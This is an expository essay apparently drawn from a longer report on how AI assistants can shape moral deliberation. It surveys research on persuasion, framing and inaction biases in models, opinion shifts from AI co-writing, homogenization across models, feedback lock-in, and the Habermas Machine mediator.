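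A decision about money is a tougher test of persuasion than a rating. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. But the average pledge was £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without any discussion, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

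Nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone, so the result doesn't show that AI can't change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues did tell theirs to persuade, and people gave away more of a £1 bonus. In the lottery experiment, the AI seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all twenty trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost exactly the same as the human advisers' average. The AI's own moral choices were therefore a poor guide to its advice, and convincing advice did not necessarily change what people did.

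The best evidence on a currently debated moral issue comes from *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. A questionnaire had identified which moral concerns mattered most to each person, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority, and GPT-4o tailored its arguments to those concerns. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later.

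This experiment was far larger than the ones in which moral shifts lasted two weeks, and its result makes it hard to believe that AI conversations generally change moral views permanently. The subject may explain the difference. Friends and relatives can persuade someone to return to their earlier opinion on transgender rights, but few of them have a view on pushing strangers off bridges, so a changed answer about that can last because nobody challenges it. Many of the questions a rapid reflection would cover, such as who should own distant galaxies, are also ones on which few friends and relatives have a view. If people discuss these questions mainly with their AI assistants, they may hear little that would change their minds back.

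## How framing steers moral conclusions without argument

An assistant can affect a moral conclusion without arguing for anything. When someone asks for help with a question, the assistant usually restates it, decides what to mention first, lists some options and perhaps writes a draft for them to edit. Any of these choices can cause a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by the wording or order of the same facts.

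A list of options can steer a choice even when nobody recommends one. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases Analysis Report* (2025) describes the decoy effect, using a choice between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one. When the seller adds a third subscription that is also expensive but clearly worse, more people choose the original expensive one. Moral choices may be harder to sway than magazine choices, but if a man asks an AI what to do about his brother's unpaid debt, a list that includes "sue him" would make a stern letter look moderate.

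### Framing and order effects in people

The best-known framing experiment is in the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students who read this version chose the first programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although it was the same in both versions.

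Some of this difference may be reasonable. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the first programme better than it sounds in the other version. But few of the students would have thought that the choice between "saved" and "die" should decide a question about hundreds of lives.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to protect people much from framing effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and people outside universities. Everyone judged pairs of moral dilemmas, including the trolley cases, in an order that varied from person to person. People who have just considered pushing a stranger off a bridge tend to judge pulling a switch to divert the trolley more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The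 philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's. The order also changed which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or of wording in a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues did no better. The delay was short, so the experiment doesn't show that years of thought would fail too. But if the order of two examples can change which principle a professional endorses, an assistant could move an ordinary user towards a principle by choosing which example to give her first.

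### Models that answer "no" both ways

Framing also affects the moral choices language models make. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In some, a person's own interests conflicted with the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

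The models also tended to answer "no". The researchers adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked about each one in two opposite ways, such as whether it would be wrong to do something and whether it would be wrong not to. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. Suppose a woman knows that her friend's husband is having an affair. A model with this bias may say no when she asks whether she should tell her friend, and also say no when she asks whether she should keep it to herself. She would normally ask only once, so she would get a clear answer without finding out that it depended on her phrasing.

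Nobody seems to have intended these biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and a third version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of individual answers, and a person rating one answer at a time can't see that the model would have contradicted it if the question had been worded differently.

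Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and the driver's friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Its answers both favor inaction but are inconsistent about what should happen to the deer.

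Eight models gave this double "no" in 6% to 55% of the pairs, averaging 30%. Lee and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping only scenarios on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. In a random sample from the larger pool, the average was about 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested separately, gave a double "no" in 18% of the hard pairs.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average from 30% to 14%, though part of the improvement came from models that now answered "yes" to both questions. Asking them to give a first answer, argue against it and then answer again backfired, raising the average to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that when a model chooses inaction early, it then produces reasons to support that choice. So a user who asks an assistant to argue against itself may not get a more careful judgement.

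### How much of the problem comes from forced answers

Newer models still have these biases, but in a more complicated form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A model's "no" may reflect a rejection of the proposal, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards whichever option comes second. Huang separated these causes by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels.

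On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode had a bias of 0.91 towards answering "no", with 0.70 from the word itself and 0.21 from its position. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test, which reverses the question. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. Letting models reason first reduced some of these biases but not others. Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its highest reasoning setting.

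When Huang let the models state their decisions in ordinary sentences instead of one word, they committed to one side 97.5% of the time. Those decisions agreed closely with the same models' ratings on numerical scales, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the yes-or-no bias therefore seems to come from forcing a one-word answer. Most people don't do that when they talk to an assistant, so the figures from Cheung and colleagues probably overstate how often this bias would affect an ordinary conversation.

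Free-text answers can still depend on how the user tells the story, which Huang did not vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, point out that models judge a dilemma as the user presents it and cannot question missing context. A woman might write that her sister refuses to help with their mother, without mentioning that the sister has three small children and lives 200 miles away. The assistant's verdict would then mostly reflect her own account, but she might take it for an outsider's opinion.

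### Contradictory advice about the trolley

A model's inconsistency matters for moral reflection only if it affects what people think. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied this in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. On 14 December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, and they kept three answers of each kind.

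A week later, they showed each participant one of these answers and asked about either the bridge case or the switch case. The advice moved judgements in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Telling people the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have done so. Participants had been randomly assigned which answer to read, so if they could discount its influence, the two groups should have given similar accounts of what they would have thought on their own. Instead, these accounts differed by roughly as much as the judgements themselves. People had adopted the side they read about and believed they had already been on it.

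The size of these effects is uncertain because the analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. The rest could not correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect on decisions as an expert's, though it did not affect every kind of decision.

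It is also unclear whether the wording caused ChatGPT's contradictions. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so ChatGPT might have contradicted itself even if asked the identical question twice. To test whether wording affects users' conclusions through an assistant's answers, researchers would have to give people the same dilemma in different words, let each person consult an assistant, and compare their conclusions. Cheung and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, and Maier told Dolan that the effect on users was still an open question.

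### Drafts that people edit

People also use AI to help them write, and they may not think of this as getting advice. In one experiment, people wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that the assistant's opinion affected both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

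*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. As participants wrote about a public issue, an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

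The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation. Perhaps a warning is more useful against a false claim, which people can reject, than against a suggestion that draws their attention to one side of an issue. Someone writing about the death penalty who accepts a phrase about wrongful convictions has spent time thinking about them, whether or not she trusts the software.

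The suggestions contained some argument, so this is not purely a matter of wording. But nobody tried to convince the participants in conversation, and they could delete anything they disliked. The researchers had also biased the assistant on purpose, and participants answered the survey soon after writing.

Drafting would be a large part of any rapid moral deliberation. If delegates have a month to write a constitution, many will ask an assistant for a first draft of a clause and then edit it. They may argue for days about whether the clause should give digital minds "protections" or "strong protections" without asking whether it should give them votes.

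### One question asked in two ways

A fuller example is the question of whether people should try to reduce the suffering of wild animals. An assistant could open the discussion with "What do people owe to wild animals that are suffering?" or "When is it right for people to interfere with nature?" Both sound neutral, and a textbook could use either as a chapter title, but they bring different things to mind.

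| | What do people owe to wild animals that are suffering? | When is it right for people to interfere with nature? |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Individual animals | Species and ecosystems |
| What needs a justification | Leaving animals to suffer | Changing how they live |
| A fact likely to come up early | Most young wild animals die soon after birth, many of them painfully | Changing the numbers of one species affects others in ways that are hard to predict |
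| A likely precedent | Vaccine baits, which cleared fox rabies from much of western Europe | Cane toads, which people took to Australia to eat beetles and which became a pest |
| An obvious expert | A vet | An ecologist |
| A natural next question | Which kinds of suffering could people relieve first? | What could go wrong? |

Everything in the table is true, but neither precedent is quite fair. The rabies campaign was largely meant to protect people, and the toads were meant to protect sugar cane. Still, each would seem a natural example under its own heading.

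A thorough assistant would raise the main points from both columns whichever question it began with, but the opening question would still affect how much each point counted. If the discussion starts from what people owe to animals, the danger of upsetting an ecosystem comes up as a practical difficulty and a reason to be careful and start small. If it starts from interference, the same danger is the main reason to leave nature alone, and the animals' pain becomes a possible reason for an exception. A woman with no firm view could reasonably end the first discussion in favour of research into wildlife vaccines, and the second in favour of leaving wild animals alone except where people have harmed them.

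The second opening also treats doing nothing as the default, so a model with a bias towards inaction might push her further in that direction. Nobody has run this comparison, and people with settled opinions might reach the same conclusion with either opening. But most people have never thought much about wild animal suffering, and many questions in a long reflection would be just as unfamiliar.

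### What a summary leaves out

Speed makes framing harder to notice, because someone in a hurry reads only a summary and never sees the considerations the assistant left out. Suppose there are forty considerations about wild animal suffering, twenty for intervening and twenty against, and a summary has room for eight. Even if the assistant picks them at random, there is about a 24% chance that six or more will be on the same side. So a reader who sees six reasons for intervening and two against can't tell whether most of the considerations favor intervening, the assistant is biased, or the imbalance is due to chance. Someone with time to read all forty would see that they were evenly split.

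A person who thinks about a moral question for ten years will also hear other people put it in their own words. If they instead spend three months on it with one AI assistant, they may hear that assistant's wording a hundred times. They could ask for other wordings, but they won't think to ask unless they suspect that the first one affects their conclusion.

Extra time alone may not protect people from framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants did no better after a pause, even when encouraged to think of other descriptions themselves. This suggests, though it hardly proves, that slow reflection protects people mainly by exposing them to descriptions they would not have thought of.

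### Teachers and books also frame questions

An obvious reply is that nobody has ever thought about ethics without someone else's framing. A philosophy lecturer who teaches the trolley problem in week one and duties to distant strangers in week ten frames the subject for her students, and so does a parent who asks a child how he would feel if someone took his toy. Even a teacher who only asks questions has to choose them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that Socrates, or an AI modelled on him, could be completely open about values, because something would have to determine which questions and objections it raised.

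Framing alone does not make a conclusion the assistant's. Demanding an assistant that doesn't frame anything would be unreasonable, since it could not even put a question into words. But an AI's framing differs from a teacher's or a book's in some important ways.

Every reader of a book gets the same text, so if it ignores ecology, reviewers can point that out and readers can find the criticism. An assistant's summary is usually written for one person in a private conversation, so no critic reads it. It also follows the user's wording more closely than a book could. A user who asks about interfering with nature may get a careful, well-organised answer about interference, and mistake it for independent support for the framing she supplied.

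An assistant can also change without its users noticing. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A lecturer may change her mind too, but she is unlikely to do so overnight. And if millions of people use the same assistant, they may all get the same framing, whereas different lecturers frame questions differently.

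One advantage of AI over human teachers is that people can test how much its answers depend on phrasing. A lecturer would remember earlier versions of a question, but researchers can ask a model the same question in fifty wordings, starting afresh each time. A user can try a few wordings in separate conversations in a few minutes. If the assistant tells her to intervene in one and to leave the animals alone in another, she shouldn't yet rely on either answer.

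## What happens when many deliberators consult similar models

Even if an assistant's influence on one person is too small to worry about, it may matter a great deal if it pushes everyone the same way. When a thousand people think about a question separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, because one person remembers what another overlooks. If they all consult an assistant that never mentions fish, they may all forget to consider them.

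### How many independent judgements a crowd contains

Suppose 1,000 people estimate what percentage of the hens on a farm have broken bones, and a vet then examines the hens. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the average estimate will typically be off by about 0.8 points, which is 25 divided by the square root of 1,000.

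Averaging helps much less if people tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two people's errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Let n people have errors with the same variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation. The sum of their errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m unrelated judgements has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

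m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 people, a correlation of only 0.01 leaves the equivalent of about 91 independent judgements, and a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 10. In the second case, the average estimate would typically be off by about 8 points. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because the effective number of independent judgements cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 in this case.

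Majority votes are also less reliable when voters' errors are correlated. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) points out that real voters' opinions are correlated because people talk to one another. Correlated votes behave roughly, though not exactly, like a smaller number of independent ones. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,000 independent voters is almost certain to be right, compared with about 97% of the time in a group of 91 and about 73% in a group of nine.

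A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. In the invented swap comparison about eating meat, the choice between two assistants accounted for only 11% of the variance in people's ratings. If the same pattern held in the estimates about hens, and everyone used the same one of the two assistants without knowing which way it leans, that lean would be the only thing people's errors had in common. The correlation between their errors would then also be 0.11. Even though each person did most of her own thinking, averaging 1,000 people's estimates would be only about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones.

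Using different assistants could restore much of that benefit. If the 1,000 people split equally among ten assistants with unrelated errors of the same typical size, their judgements would be worth about 84 independent ones. If the assistants' own errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would drop to about 16.

The formula treats the size of individual errors as fixed, but a good assistant would make them smaller. Suppose it cuts the standard deviation of people's errors from 25 points to 5 and raises the correlation to 0.5. Each person has good reason to use the assistant, because it makes their own estimate five times as accurate, but when everyone uses it, the crowd's average typically misses by about 3.5 points instead of 0.8.

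The calculation also assumes a simple average, equal variances and equal correlations, whereas people form clusters of friends, parties and professions. More importantly, it applies only to questions that have a correct answer. If moral realism is true, these include moral questions such as whether it is wrong to keep hens, although nobody could measure the errors the way a vet can count broken bones. If moral realism is false, there are no errors to cancel out. People might still object to a shared influence, because they wanted the outcome to reflect what they cared about and not what one company's assistant happened to mention.

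### Different companies' models give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 requests that have no single right answer, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers scored how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

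These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues gave only a rough reference point, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Pairs of these answers typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose, but not all of it, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

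When Schaeffer and colleagues tried 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers again compared time to a river, although time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither study collected answers from people, who have also long compared time to rivers.

Models that produce similar metaphors may not give similar moral advice. Cheung and colleagues' result is more relevant, since the four models they tested, taken together, chose the altruistic option far more often when it meant doing nothing. But Huang found that newer models from different companies had different yes-or-no biases, so it would be wrong to assume every model has the same faults.

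Models may plausibly share moral leanings because of how they are trained. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping training data, or train on text generated by other companies' models, but could not confirm either. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* adds that training on people's ratings can favour the values of the social groups that design the models. The formula requires the correlation between different assistants' errors on questions that matter to a moral debate, which nobody has yet measured.

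### Writing and choices that grow more alike

The similarity of models would matter less if people kept their own views while using them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of these used it only lightly, for facts or criticism, and 12 refused to let it write anything. Among the heavy users, nearly 70% more essays were neutral on the question.

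People chose how heavily to use the AI, so this figure does not show that the AI made them neutral. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be happy to let software write her essay. A neutral essay may also be the more sensible one. But if many people with different views all submit careful essays about both sides, a reader will learn very little about what the public thinks.

Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Experts had commented on the drafts, and the students had then revised them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays in different ways. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in much the same direction,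 towards a kind of essay that no student had written.

Even a request to correct only the grammar could change what an essay argued. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the point by changing this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A delegate who asked for a quick tidy-up of a draft clause could easily miss such a change.

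Other studies found that writing can improve while becoming less varied. According to a review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an AI made individual stories better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became more similar when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used AI to come up with ideas felt more productive, but their ideas became more alike. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and reported that AI made the writing more uniform but, more reassuringly, kept the core content.

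This kind of homogenization is almost impossible for an individual user to notice. *The convergence paradox* points out that variety is a property of a group of texts, not of any single text. A woman who writes a thoughtful paragraph about wild animals with an assistant's help cannot know that 10,000 others have just written nearly the same paragraph.

Decisions can converge, just as prose can. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 decision tasks in which people's choices became more alike after they talked to a chatbot. The researchers had asked experts to assume that the chatbot would be sycophantic, flattering people and backing the view they already held, and to predict the result. Such a chatbot should drive people apart, and 82.3% of the experts failed to predict the convergence. Sycophancy is still a danger for individuals, but it may not keep a society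 from drifting towards one opinion.

### Models that learn from the people they advise

People also influence models, because developers train new versions on what people write and which answers they like. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what could happen if the same opinions kept circulating between people and AI. In its model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly receives a little evidence of her own, which is noisy but right on average. She tells the AI what she believes, the AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and she updates her belief in response.

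She mistakenly treats the AI's announcement as new evidence, although it partly consists of what she said earlier. It is as if she told a friend a rumour, later heard it back from him, and took this as confirmation. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and the AI passes her extra confidence on to everyone else.

Whether this echoed confidence grows or fades depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the echoed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially and outweigh new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. The group then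 becomes certain of a wrong answer, set largely by chance errors in the early evidence. At a value of 1.1, a piece of early evidence would carry more than 13,000 times its original weight after 100 round trips.

With 100 people, the danger begins at a seemingly low level of trust, once both weights exceed 0.1. This threshold depends on the AI giving each person the same weight however many people there are. An AI that worked more like an opinion poll would give each person less weight as the number of people grew, so a larger population would be no more dangerous. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount large groups in this way. Their model also leaves out conversations between people, and nobody in it realises she is hearing her own opinion again.

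They then simulated the process in words. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority's only information was what those people had told it. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions started out divided and ended up close together near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, because AI characters may agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models reach more agreement than people do.

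The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models for a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Each of the three times the site switched to an updated model, the trend in variety bent downwards. Among the heaviest users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, though only two of these results were statistically significant.

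The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped. An update could change what people talk about simply because the new model is better at something. The result fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't show that users were getting their own opinions back.

Faster deliberation could speed up such a feedback loop. If developers retrained an assistant every week on a convention's debates so far, the delegates might notice how well its advice fit their concerns, but they would struggle to tell how much of it merely repeated the previous week's majority view.

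### A machine designed to find agreement

Some AI systems are designed to bring deliberators' views closer together. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for this purpose and called it the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the mediator with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

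Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The machine uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election, then shows the group the top statements. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine then revises the statement in the same way, and the group votes again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another.

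To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered that person a large bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, since the human mediators had some training but were not professionals. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

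People also changed their minds. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in a comparison condition where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

The machine treated minorities fairly well by the researchers' measure. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But even though the later statements gave minorities more than proportional weight, people's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

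The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. To check whether the AI had caused these shifts, the researchers tested whether groups that read more slanted statements changed their views more. They found no significant link and concluded that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts. But this test relies on differences between groups, so it could miss a slant that affected every group equally. Repeating the assembly with a different company's model would be a better check.

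In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such a system might write short, bland statements if it had to satisfy thousands of people. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, which would let people inspect the statements at every stage. But if one model wrote all the statements, any slant in the model would affect all 100 tables, and combining the tables would not remove it.

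Minority views may also fare worse in ordinary AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that summaries can depend on the order in which the model receives opinions.

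*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection of principle from Volpe, who argues that the Habermas Machine rests on a misreading of Habermas, because he did not think that people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. AI can help a group without writing its conclusion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) found that group discussions were better, especially where people disagreed, if participants had first talked through their own views with a chatbot that did not steer them.

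### Evidence, bias or pressure

People who consult similar models might come to agree because the models gave them better evidence, because the models share a bias, or because some people don't want to disagree with the majority. Suppose 80% of a convention's delegates arrive undecided about whether digital minds can suffer, and a month later 90% say they can't. The delegates may have learned some neuroscience. Their assistants may all have been trained by companies that would rather sell digital minds than grant them rights. Or the doubters may have noticed a majority forming and kept quiet.

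Social pressure can come from an AI as well as from people. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) cites research in which a smaller majority was enough to make people give in when it included a language model. They may have done so partly because they respected the AI's judgement. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, while another thought AI was not yet developed enough to trust on such questions.

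Measuring agreement before and after a deliberation can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict the same rise in agreement. Researchers would have to change one part of the process at a time.

| What researchers change | If better evidence caused the agreement | If a shared model bias caused it | If social pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a model with very different training | They reach the same conclusion | They reach a different conclusion | They still agree, perhaps on a different view |
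| People get the same facts from a booklet by writers on both sides, with no AI | They reach the same conclusion | They agree less, or on something else | They still agree if they can see one another's views |
| People answer in private and never learn what others think | They still agree | They still agree | They agree much less |

The booklet is useful for the test in the top row because two popular assistants could have the same bias, so swapping one for the other would not be enough. Recording the conclusions the models reach on their own would also help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) proposes a similar comparison of essays written by students, by AI, and by students using AI. If the essays students write with AI closely resemble the AI's own, the AI has replaced the students' thinking more than it has helped it.

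Researchers can also check whether people converged on the right answers to the factual questions in a debate, for example whether the delegates got the neuroscience right.

The Habermas Machine experiments rule out some explanations for why participants' views converged. Seeing other people's opinions was not enough, because participants who only read and rated them did not converge. The effect may not be specific to AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won. Participants wrote in private, which should have reduced social pressure, but a group statement still gives a fairly good idea of what most of the group thinks. The machine did not check facts and the citizens' assembly did not hear from experts, so any new evidence had to come from other participants.

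### When agreement is progress

Successful deliberation often ends in agreement. Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and few people regret the loss of variety. Tessler and colleagues give a smaller example in their 2026 follow-up. In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, perhaps to the elderly or to those in most urgent need. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the trade-offs for 20 years, while people waited for kidneys, before producing a new system that weighs ten factors and won wide praise. If an AI could have helped them reach the same agreement in one year, it would be perverse to complain that their opinions had become less diverse.

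But a group can also agree because it knows too little. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* uses a computer model to show that people with conflicting interests may reach a consensus they would not keep if they had all the facts. Real agreement about kidneys required patients to say what the existing rules had done to them, some of which the experts had not known.

Disagreement can prompt people to share information that others lack. In Ding and Pivato's mathematical model, people hold different pieces of evidence, but explaining a piece takes effort, so they do it only when they disagree with the majority. If one person speaks at a time and everyone absorbs what each speaker says, the group reaches the decision it would have made if everyone had all the evidence. This result holds only under certain conditions. For example, if the public evidence favours one side at the start,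 at least one person has to disagree with that side. An assistant that gives everyone the same persuasive briefing before a meeting could remove that disagreement, and people would then keep what they know to themselves.

Pace also matters in this model. If all the dissenters present evidence at once, before anyone has time to absorb it, a larger group can get stuck on the wrong answer. The model is highly simplified, but it gives a reason to worry when AI systems supply arguments faster than people can take them in.

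Agreement may also weaken later debate. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer (2014) argued that once people reach a consensus, they stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones and become afraid to dissent. They took the point about forgetting partly from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people hold even a true opinion like a prejudice if nobody contests it. Their argument was theoretical, and they noted that nobody had yet tested it. Existing research suggested that conflict can improve a group's decisions, but it had looked only at the discussion before an agreement.

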